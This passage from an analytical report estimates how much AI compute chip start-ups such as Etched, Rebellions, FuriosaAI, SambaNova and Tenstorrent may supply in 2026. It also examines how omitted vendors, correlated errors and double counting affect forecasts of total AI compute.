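Tenstorrent's chief executive, Jim Keller, thinks AI is lowering this barrier. In Financiarul's *Jim Keller explică de ce finanțarea Tenstorrent nu acoperă mai mulți ani*, he describes using Claude to build a software translator without writing any code himself. Keller has an interest in persuading buyers that Nvidia's software advantage is shrinking, but if he is right, the next start-ups will have an easier time than Rebellions did.

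Customer testing can start quickly. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Is Losing Top Talent to $21B AI Chip Startup* reports Etched's claim that it was running inference 44 days after its test chips arrived, a step that usually takes at least six months. The chips came off TSMC's production line in early 2026, customers were testing systems by June, and the first rack shipped in July. Rebellions has been testing its newer chip with Elon Musk's company xAI. Such tests take considerable time and money from the customer, so they show interest, but they don't oblige anyone to buy.

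Volume production requires a lot of cash, because a start-up has to pay suppliers before its customers pay for the finished systems. Keller said that even the $1.5 billion Tenstorrent raised in October would not fund several years of operation, since component prices had risen and suppliers had tightened their payment terms. The choice of suppliers also affects which shortages a start-up faces. Samsung both makes and packages Rebellions' new chip, so Rebellions does not have to compete for TSMC's packaging capacity. Etched uses TSMC, and its systems combine SRAM with HBM, a scarce type of memory that Nvidia also needs.

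Start-ups also have to get their systems built. Etched opened its own factory in Taiwan, while SambaNova is relying on the server maker Supermicro to assemble, test and support its racks. Cerebras secured enough wafers and production lines but fell short at the last step, finding data-centre space.

Several start-ups, including FuriosaAI and SambaNova, have designed products that can run in ordinary air-cooled data centres. FuriosaAI's RNGD card draws only 180 watts. SambaNova's new rack draws 20 kilowatts on average, compared with about 100 kilowatts for the processors alone in a 72-chip Nvidia GB300 rack. A low-power rack usually contains less compute, however.

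### Intel's Gaudi and Graphcore

Intel's Gaudi accelerators, though not from a specialised vendor, show how a finished chip can fail to sell even with a rich company behind it. The Gaudi 3 had competitive specifications, with a peak 8-bit speed of about 1,835 trillion operations per second, or 93% of an H100's. TSMC made the chip, and server makers including Dell and Supermicro agreed to sell systems using it. Intel listed a set of eight for $125,000, or about $15,600 per chip, well below the price of an H100.

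Intel aimed to sell $500 million of Gaudi chips in 2024. That October its then chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, told investors that the company would miss the target. He blamed the transition from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and software that was not easy enough to use.

The $500 million target was modest. At the list price, that would buy 32,000 Gaudi 3 chips, or about 30,000 H100e, roughly as much compute as Cambricon sold in 2025.

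Intel's reported plan for 2025 was 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips. At list price these would have cost at least $3.1 billion, more than six times the target Intel had just missed. In January 2025 Intel decided not to sell Falcon Shores, Gaudi 3's planned successor, which gave customers another reason not to adapt their software to Intel's accelerators. In mid-2025 the company wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory. If this was all finished Gaudi 3 chips, it would amount to at least 23,000 of them, and more if they cost Intel less than the list price to make.

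A forecaster who took the 2025 plan at face value would have estimated Intel's supply at 185,000 to 232,000 H100e, or 1.4% to 1.7% of the compute supplied worldwide that year. Intel could already get wafers and systems built, which start-ups worry about, but too few customers wanted its systems.

Graphcore, a British start-up, ran into the same problem with far less money to absorb the losses. Investors valued it at about $2.8 billion at the end of 2020, when it already had working chips, its own software and systems on sale. Its 2022 revenue was $2.7 million, enough to buy about 100 H100s at $25,000 each, and it lost about $205 million before tax. SoftBank bought the company in July 2024 for a reported price of about $600 million, less than the roughly $700 million investors had put in.

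Demand for inference is now much higher, and shortages of memory and packaging limit how much the large designers can sell, so buyers have more reason than before to try an unfamiliar chip. But Graphcore never achieved large sales, even though its peak valuation was similar to those of FuriosaAI and Rebellions today, so a high valuation is poor evidence that large sales will follow.

### What the start-ups have announced

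FuriosaAI gives the clearest figure. FuriosaAI expects to produce 20,000 RNGD cards in 2026 and more than 40,000 in 2027. Each performs 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to ServerNews' *Samsung запустила в Южной Корее NPUaaS на базе ИИ-ускорителей FuriosaAI RNGD*, which is the same peak speed as Cambricon's Siyuan 590:

20,000 × (512 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 5,200 H100e

That is about 0.015% of the compute the world may add in 2026. Báo Mới's *FuriosaAI huy động 620 triệu USD, mở rộng sản xuất chip AI* notes that the 20,000 is a production plan and that FuriosaAI has not disclosed how many cards it has delivered. Still, the plan is fairly believable because the card has been in mass production since January and has several paying users. Samsung's IT services company, Samsung SDS, rents it out through its cloud, and LG runs its own AI models on it.

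Rebellions provides revenue figures rather than unit sales. ZDNet Korea estimates that it earned about 35 billion won in 2025, the most of any Korean AI chip start-up, and reports a target of about 90 billion won ($68 million) for 2026. The increase depends on its new Rebel100 chip, which was due to ship in the second half of the year. Clubic's *Cette start-up coréenne va casser les prix de l'IA* reports that a rack of 32 Rebel100s delivers 64 petaflops at 8-bit precision, so each chip provides about one H100e of compute.

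Rebellions raised $400 million in March to expand production and enter the US market (Rebellions (2026)). It had hoped to list its shares in the last quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027, using sales of the new chip to attract investors. By July it was preparing to list in the first half of 2027, according to Wang (2026), in *Rebellions' IPO plan tests market appetite for inference chips*.

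SambaNova's valuation has risen sharply without comparable evidence of sales growth. In late 2025 Intel was reportedly trying to buy it for about $1.6 billion, including debt (Verdict's *SambaNova introduces SN50 chip, secures $350m for expansion*). By July 2026 investors valued it at $11 billion (Verdict's *SambaNova reaches $11bn valuation in $1bn Series F close*). In February 2026 SambaNova had reported record bookings and revenue for 2025 but gave no figure for either.

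In November, SambaNova (2026) announced that Supermicro was "initially planning for" 10,000 of its new SN50 chips, the largest number SambaNova has published. The companies say the resulting capacity will arrive in 2027. A week earlier, SambaNova (2026) had said that Oracle planned to install SN50s in its data centres, but the announcement gave no quantity and included a disclaimer that it was not a commitment.

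Converting the SN50 to H100e requires a guess. SambaNova says the SN50 has five times the compute of its predecessor, the SN40L, which was rated at 638 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the comparison uses the new chip's 8-bit speed, each SN50 is worth about 1.6 H100e, and 10,000 of them would provide about 16,000 H100e.

Etched has the largest contracts but has been delivering for only a few months. Its first customer, the trading firm Jane Street, also led its August funding round, so that sale is weak evidence of demand from companies without a stake in Etched. Etched (2026) says it has more than $1 billion in other contracts, with AI companies and cloud providers. It had already announced contracts worth $1 billion in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street*). Its valuation doubled between July and August while the published contract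 total stayed the same.

Michael Ashley Schulman of the investment firm Cerity Partners, quoted by Inc. Russia (2026), called Etched's technology impressive but pointed out that many strong chips have never led to lasting businesses. He added that Etched has almost no public financial record. Keller objects to highly specialised chips in general because AI models change faster than companies can rebuild data centres, so hardware designed around particular parts of today's models may soon be obsolete. Etched says its systems already run several kinds of model, including some that do not use the transformer design behind most language models.

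Etched's plans for 2027 far exceed its announced contracts. ServerNews' *Etched заключил контракты на поставку чипов для ИИ-инференса* reports that Etched has built a 2 MW data centre and aims to reach gigawatt scale by 2027. If Etched's chips provided as much compute per watt as Nvidia's GB300, a one-gigawatt data centre would hold about 900,000 H100e. Even at a quarter of Nvidia's price, that compute would cost $3.8 billion, nearly four times the value of the contracts.

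Tenstorrent sells complete servers and also licenses its designs to other chip companies, so some of its revenue does not come from accelerators. Tenstorrent (2026) described its largest deployment as more than 120 Galaxy servers at the Japanese company ai&. Each Galaxy has 32 chips, and each chip can perform up to 745 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the deployment is equivalent to about 1,400 H100e. Keller has also mentioned unit sales of $50 million but did not say what period they cover.

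Tenstorrent held takeover talks with Intel and Qualcomm earlier in 2026 but chose to raise money instead, according to ServerNews' *Tenstorrent завершила раунд финансирования на $1,5 млрд с оценкой $6,2 млрд*. It plans to use the money for volume manufacturing (Tenstorrent, 2026), and Keller aims to triple revenue in 2027. A sale to Intel would have removed Tenstorrent from the specialised vendors' share of compute, as Nvidia's deal with Groq removed Groq.

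### An upper estimate for 2026

The estimate below is intentionally high. Where only a start-up's revenue is available, it uses an assumed price of about $4,250 per H100e, a quarter of what Nvidia charges for the same peak compute. Rebellions advertises savings of up to 75% compared with Nvidia's processors. A lower assumed price raises the estimate because the same revenue then corresponds to more compute.

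| Company | Assumption for 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Etched | Delivers a quarter of $1 billion in contracts | 59,000 |
| Rebellions | Meets its revenue target, entirely from accelerators | 16,000 |
| SambaNova | Ships 10,000 SN50s, a year ahead of the Supermicro plan | 16,000 |
| Tenstorrent | Sells $50 million of accelerators | 12,000 |
| FuriosaAI | Produces and delivers all 20,000 cards | 5,000 |
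| d-Matrix, Positron, MatX and others | Allowance without sales figures | 20,000 |
| Total | | 128,000 |

The total is just under 0.4% of the 34 million H100e that the world may add in 2026. It is also less than Intel alone would have supplied in 2025 if its Gaudi plan had succeeded.

A likelier figure is about 43,000 H100e, or 0.13% of new compute. This assumes that the start-ups charge half Nvidia's price, that Etched delivers $50 million of systems and SambaNova 5,000 chips, and that the remaining companies supply half their allowance. FuriosaAI's figure stays the same. The allowance is the weakest part of both estimates, because it is a guess about other chip start-ups, such as the American companies d-Matrix, Positron and MatX.

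Etched is the company most likely to prove the upper estimate too low. If it delivered all $1 billion of its contracts by the end of December at the assumed price, it would supply 235,000 H100e and raise the group's share to about 0.9%. That would be unusually fast for a company that shipped its first rack in July. A large order from xAI would help Rebellions, but chips ordered late in the year would mostly count towards 2027.

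Better evidence may be available soon. Rebellions will have to publish detailed accounts if it goes ahead with its listing, and Tenstorrent intends to start reporting its revenue. For Etched and SambaNova, even a count of racks delivered would be more informative than news of another funding round.

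## What fragmentation does to forecasts of total compute

Forecasts of the world's AI compute usually leave out start-ups and other specialised vendors, and lose little accuracy by doing so. Even if the omitted vendors supplied a tenth of the world's compute, a forecast without them would lag the true total by only about six weeks at the current rate of growth. Errors in the growth rate matter far more. Epoch AI's trend in chip sales shows this, as does the compute forecast that accompanied AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

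### Epoch AI's trend

Epoch AI adds up its estimates for each chip designer and fits an exponential trend to the total compute sold each quarter. In January 2026, it put growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, it revised this to about 2.5 times a year since 2024, following growth of roughly six times in 2023. The revision raised the estimated doubling time for new capacity from seven months to nine.

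Most of the difference comes from the choice of period, because the January data already contained the slowdown. In those data, new compute grew almost sixfold between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023, as Nvidia's H100 took over the market. It then grew 2.6-fold a year, from 925,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025. The 3.3 figure averaged the two periods, so anyone who extended it into later years assumed that something like the 2023 surge would happen again.

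The new rate may not last either. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July, but the Vera Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion the following quarter.

Cambricon is the only specialised vendor in Epoch AI's database. The January trend also used data on Nvidia from the start of 2022, on Google from the end of that year, and on the other designers only from 2024. Epoch AI expected this uneven coverage to have little effect on the growth rate, and a rough calculation supports that. If designers with 10% of the market enter the data halfway through a four-year period, the fitted rate rises from about 3.2 to 3.3. Google's late entry probably had a slightly larger effect, because Google supplied about a fifth of the counted compute in early 2023.

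### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Dean did not add up vendors' sales, but multiplied two growth rates:

chip efficiency × chip output = 1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2 times a year

The first rate extends a historical trend. The second is based on packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Dean expected to limit production. Dean assumed that raw capacity for both would double each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

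Dean set the starting level by estimating Nvidia's output and assuming that it was about 60% of the market. Spending figures gave a similar share. Buyers probably spent about $180 billion on AI chips in 2024, when Nvidia's chip revenue was about $100 billion.

The forecast does not list small vendors separately. They are part of the 40% that Nvidia did not supply. Cerebras appears only in a table about inference, where Dean rates one WSE-3 as equal to 5,800 H100s by memory bandwidth, though it equals about eight by peak arithmetic performance. Dean also excludes any chip with less than about a quarter of an H100's processing performance, however many are sold. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 and FuriosaAI's RNGD, at 26%, only just qualify.

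Dean's forecast for 2025 was somewhat low. Dean predicted 11 million H100e of new compute and a stock of 18 million, while Epoch AI's data imply 13.7 million and 20 million. One possible reason is Dean's allowance for manufacturing difficulty. Without it, Dean's two rates would have given growth of 2.7 times a year, the same rate Epoch AI later estimated for new compute in 2025.

The comparison also depends on whether "available" compute means chips sold or chips running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to install, or 12 million if they take two. Dean's figure of 18 million therefore falls between the number sold and the number running.

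AI Futures Project, the scenario's publisher, has graded it twice. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged compute growth "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI progress overall was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. That calculation no longer included the compute predictions for late 2025, so it is little help in judging Dean's forecast.

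The table compares Dean's figures with Epoch AI's two growth rates, starting from 13.7 million H100e of new compute in 2025 and a stock of 20 million.

| Basis | New compute, 2026 | New compute, 2027 | Stock, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast | 25 million | 60 million | 100 million |
| Growth of 2.5 times a year | 34 million | 86 million | 140 million |
| The same, if 10% of compute is uncounted | 38 million | 95 million | 155 million |
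| Growth of 3.3 times a year | 45 million | 149 million | 214 million |

Choosing 3.3 instead of 2.5 adds 74 million H100e to the forecast stock at the end of 2027, while a generous allowance for every uncounted designer adds 15 million.

### The error from leaving vendors out

If *s* is the uncounted share of the world's compute, the correction is:

true total = reported total ÷ (1 − *s*)

At 10%, the true total is 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 times the reported one, or 11% higher. Dividing the logarithm of that ratio by the logarithm of annual growth gives the delay in years:

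ln(1.11) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 0.115 years, or six weeks

The same omission equals a longer period of growth when the market grows slowly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, projects that annual growth will fall to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on leading-edge chips.

| Uncounted share | True total above reported total | Delay at 2.5 times a year | Delay at 1.25 times a year |
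|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2 days | 8 days |
| 3% | 3.1% | 12 days | 7 weeks |
| 10% | 11.1% | 6 weeks | nearly 6 months |

The first row is close to the combined share of Groq, Cerebras and Cambricon in 2025. The last row is Epoch AI's upper limit for all the chip designers it does not count.

A constant uncounted share has no effect on the growth rate, because it lowers every year's total by the same proportion. A rising share does have an effect. If it went from 3% to 10% over two years, true growth would be:

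2.5 × (0.97 ÷ 0.90)^(1/2) ≈ 2.6 times a year

For that to happen, the uncounted designers would have to multiply their output by about 4.7 each year. Cerebras would multiply its output by about 3.2 each year if it supplied ten times as much compute in 2027 as in 2025, and Cambricon is only roughly doubling its output in 2026. A start-up such as Etched can grow faster than that from almost nothing, but it would take several of them to change the total noticeably.

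Dean's forecast is exposed to a different error because it starts from Nvidia's share. If that share was really 65% instead of 60%, Dean's starting total was about 8% too high, which is almost as large an error as leaving out 10% of the market.

### Whether small vendors add compute or displace it

So far we have assumed that every uncounted chip adds to the world's supply. That is true only if making the chip does not use up inputs that another designer needed.

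Chips that rely on SRAM need neither HBM nor TSMC's CoWoS packaging, so when those are scarce, each extra SRAM chip adds to the total. When power or another shared input is scarce, each extra SRAM chip displaces other chips. The table shows how one extra Cerebras WSE-3 (about 8 H100e) changes the world total in each case. It compares the WSE-3 with Nvidia's GB300 when power is scarce, with Nvidia's B300 when money is scarce, and with the average chip from the four largest designers when logic wafers are scarce.

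| What is scarce | Used by one WSE-3 | Compute that other chips would provide with it | Change in world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM or CoWoS | None | None | +8 H100e |
| Logic wafers | 1 wafer | 34 H100e | −26 H100e |
| Money | $613,000 | 36 H100e | −28 H100e |
| Power | 25 kW of chip power | 45 H100e | −37 H100e |

When power is the limit, installing a Cerebras system lowers the world's total compute measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), which don't account for how fast the system answers. If just 18% of its power would otherwise have gone to GB300s, the compute lost from those GB300s cancels out the compute the Cerebras system adds.

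Fragmentation has little effect on forecasts of total compute. Cerebras's contracted sites would provide about 110,000 H100e by the end of 2027 if filled with WSE-3s, compared with 630,000 if filled with GB300s. The WSE-3s would raise the compute that the world adds over 2026 and 2027 by 0.1% if they displaced no other chips, and lower it by 0.4% if they displaced only GB300s.

Other specialised vendors can add less to total compute. Etched needs HBM and TSMC wafers, so during a shortage its chips partly replace those of larger companies. Cambricon uses SMIC wafers, which Nvidia does not need, so its output mostly adds to the world total. But some of its chips may displace Huawei's more powerful ones, which are made on the same production lines.

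### Which limit binds in 2026

Components appear to be the main limit on how many chips the industry can make. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM have all been in short supply since 2023. The tightest of the three changes over time, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. *Europe 2031* assumes the supply chain is already running near its maximum, so new data centres in Europe would mostly change where chips go rather than how many exist.

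Memory prices support this view. TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to more than double in 2027. Buyers would be unlikely to pay so much for memory if they had nowhere to install the finished chips.

Rental prices are less informative because a rise can come from too few chips or too few data centres. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a graphics processor rose by about 30% in early 2026, which shows a shortage of running compute but not its cause.

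Cerebras is short of data centres, and Broadcom's customers may be too, but not every company has this problem. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

Components probably limit the number of chips sold in 2026, while data centres delay their use at some companies. Chips that rely on SRAM therefore add to total sales. The largest addition may come from Nvidia's Groq 3, which could provide 950,000 H100e if the forecast of 6,000 racks is right. That would be nearly 4% of the new compute in Dean's forecast for 2026. A model based on HBM and packaging cannot predict sales of this type of chip.

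Chips from one designer will probably displace those of others more often in 2027. Dean expected logic wafers to remain plentiful until then, with AI using no more than about 40% of TSMC's combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity. SemiAnalysis now forecasts that AI will take 86% of the 3 nm output alone. The 5 nm process that Cerebras uses is less constrained, but if it also reaches capacity, each wafer Cerebras uses will deprive other designers of about four times as much compute as the wafer provides.

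### When many suppliers make a forecast safer

A market with many suppliers can be easier to forecast than one with a single supplier, because one company's unexpected success may offset another's shortfall. This helps less if the companies tend to miss their forecasts at the same time.

Suppose the forecast for each vendor has a typical percentage error σ (its standard deviation). Let *w* be a vendor's share of the market and ρ the correlation between any two vendors' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The typical error in the total is:

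σ × √(Σ*w*² + ρ(1 − Σ*w*²))

The sum of the squared market shares, Σ*w*², is a common measure of concentration. It accounts for the vendors' separate errors, and the second term accounts for the errors that each pair of vendors shares. Using market shares from the last quarter of 2025, Σ*w*² is about 0.48, mostly because of Nvidia's share.

| Market | Σ*w*² | Error if ρ = 0 | Error if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
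| Shares in the last quarter of 2025 | 0.48 | 0.69σ | 0.95σ |
| The same, plus ten new vendors with 1% each | 0.39 | 0.63σ | 0.94σ |
| Five equal vendors | 0.20 | 0.45σ | 0.92σ |
| An unlimited number of tiny vendors | 0 | 0 | 0.89σ |

If forecasts for individual vendors are typically 20% off, the total is about 14% off when the errors are independent and 19% off when their correlation is 0.8. Adding ten vendors would barely change the 19% figure, because shared causes account for 80% of the variance in each vendor's error, and more vendors can't remove that part.

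The formula assumes that every vendor is equally hard to forecast, but Nvidia is easier to forecast than start-ups are. Intel's missed Gaudi plan shows how far off a forecast for a small supplier can be. But if a vendor expected to have 1% of the market delivers nothing, the total falls by only 1%, while a 15% error in the forecast for Nvidia changes the total by about 10%.

### What the vendors have in common

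The true correlation is probably high. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon supplied 97% of the compute in Epoch AI's count for the last quarter of 2025, and all four depend on TSMC. An earthquake or blockade that stopped TSMC's factories would affect them all at once, and a power shortage in the regions where cloud companies are building would too.

Finance also links the chip suppliers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would need outside money or savings to keep spending at the same rate. If lenders became more cautious, orders for Nvidia's chips, TPUs and Trainium would probably all fall. Cerebras would be affected too, because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are among its customers.

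A shortage of components can instead make forecast errors for different companies negatively correlated. If TSMC can package only a fixed number of chips, capacity that Nvidia gives up goes to AMD or Google. A forecaster may then be wrong about every company and still get the total roughly right. This favours Dean's method of starting from packaging and memory capacity, at least while those limit production.

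Samsung and SMIC reduce the dependence on TSMC. Suppose TSMC's customers have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, while chips from other foundries vary independently. If only Huawei's 2.9% of the world's compute is made elsewhere, the error in the total is 0.92σ. If other foundries made a tenth of the world's compute, the error would fall to about 0.86σ, which is lower than it would be with an unlimited number of TSMC customers. A second foundry can therefore reduce forecast error more than many new chip designers would.

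Independence is an optimistic assumption, however, because power and finance would still link chips from different foundries. A correlation of 0.4 between them would put the error at 0.90σ. TSMC and Samsung also buy EUV machines from the same supplier, ASML, so a delay there would slow both foundries. Europe 2031 assumes there will be around 700 EUV machines by 2031, enough in theory to produce 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards if they made nothing else.

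SMIC is more independent because it works without EUV and sells mainly to Chinese companies. Tighter export controls could even cause offsetting forecast errors, by reducing Nvidia's sales in China and increasing demand for local chips. But SMIC could not meet that demand quickly, since its factories are almost full. Samsung's main contribution so far is the Groq 3, so much of the diversification outside China will come from Nvidia itself.

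### Counting the same chips twice

Adding more vendors to a forecast can also make it too high. If a tally leaves out a share *s* of the true total and counts a share *d* twice, the correction becomes:

true total = reported total ÷ (1 − *s* + *d*)

An omission of 3% and a double count of 3% cancel out, so a total can look accurate even though both parts are wrong.

Cerebras's cloud is one place where chips can be counted twice, because it uses AMD processors to process prompts and its own wafers to generate answers. If a tenth of the roughly 350 MW of chip power at its contracted sites went to AMD's MI355X accelerators, that would be 25,000 chips with about 64,000 H100e, compared with about 100,000 H100e from all the wafers. AMD's sales already include those chips, so adding all the compute at these sites to a count of AMD's sales would overstate the sites' contribution by nearly two-thirds.

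The risk is much larger for TPUs, because listing them under both Google and Broadcom would count more than a fifth of the world's new compute twice.

Rentals create similar problems. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's own cloud service mostly uses chips that Nvidia has sold to other companies and then rents back, as Cerebras does with some of its systems. Tallies by AI developer could count xAI's Colossus 1 data centre twice if they add what xAI owns to what Anthropic uses, because Anthropic has agreed to rent all of it. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e, which is about 1.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and several times what the specialised vendors supplied that year.

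Smuggled chips are another example. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the difference consists of smuggled Nvidia servers, their chips are already included in Nvidia's worldwide sales and should be counted separately only when estimating how much compute China has.

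### Checks from power and spending

A forecaster can also estimate total compute from the world's power use or capital spending, without listing vendors. Every chip has to be bought and powered, so these figures cover chips from companies that no database tracks.

Epoch AI estimates that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. Because the estimate is based on chip sales, it cannot independently confirm them. The same method can, however, be used to test Epoch AI's claim that adding Groq, Cerebras and Intel would make no meaningful difference. If Cerebras had shipped 1,500 to 3,000 systems, they would need 90 to 190 MW, or 0.3% to 0.6% of the total.

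An independent check would convert the capacity of actual data centres into compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how to do this for OpenAI by assigning the megawatts added each year to the Nvidia chips sold that year. On this basis, OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 provided about 1.7 million H100e. An estimate based on reported cloud computing spending of $16 billion is broadly similar.

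The conversion from power to compute is too uncertain for small vendors' share to be visible in a world total. OpenAI's figures imply about 1.1 kW per H100e, Epoch AI's world figures imply 1.5 kW, and Dean's forecast for 2025 implies about 0.8 kW. Depending on which of these rates a forecaster used, 30 GW could correspond to 27 million, 20 million or 36 million H100e, respectively. Dean forecast the compute sold by the end of 2025 to within about 10%, but expected it to need only 15 GW.

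Measuring compute by power also gives too much weight to inefficient chips. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11% in gigawatts but only 5% in H100e.

Spending provides a better check on growth. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies had $156.1 billion of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026, very close to the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected. They were on course for $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI puts recent growth in their spending at about 70% a year and the improvement in compute per dollar at about 30%:

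1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2 times a year

Epoch AI allows for growth of two to three times a year, since new compute grew 2.7 times in 2025 and spending rose similarly. The range includes the October estimate of 2.5 but not the January estimate of 3.3. Leaving out a vendor would not affect this comparison much, because a cloud company's spending includes whatever it pays Cerebras or Etched.

Fragmentation makes total compute harder to infer from spending, because chip designers charge very different prices for the same amount of compute. At $17,000 per H100e, $100 billion spent entirely on Nvidia's B300 buys 5.9 million H100e. If a quarter of the money goes to TPUs at $5,200 per H100e, the total is 9.2 million. Capital spending also covers land, buildings and ordinary servers, and the cloud companies' accounts exclude spending by buyers such as G42 and the separate company that owns Anthropic's first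 gigawatt of TPU racks.
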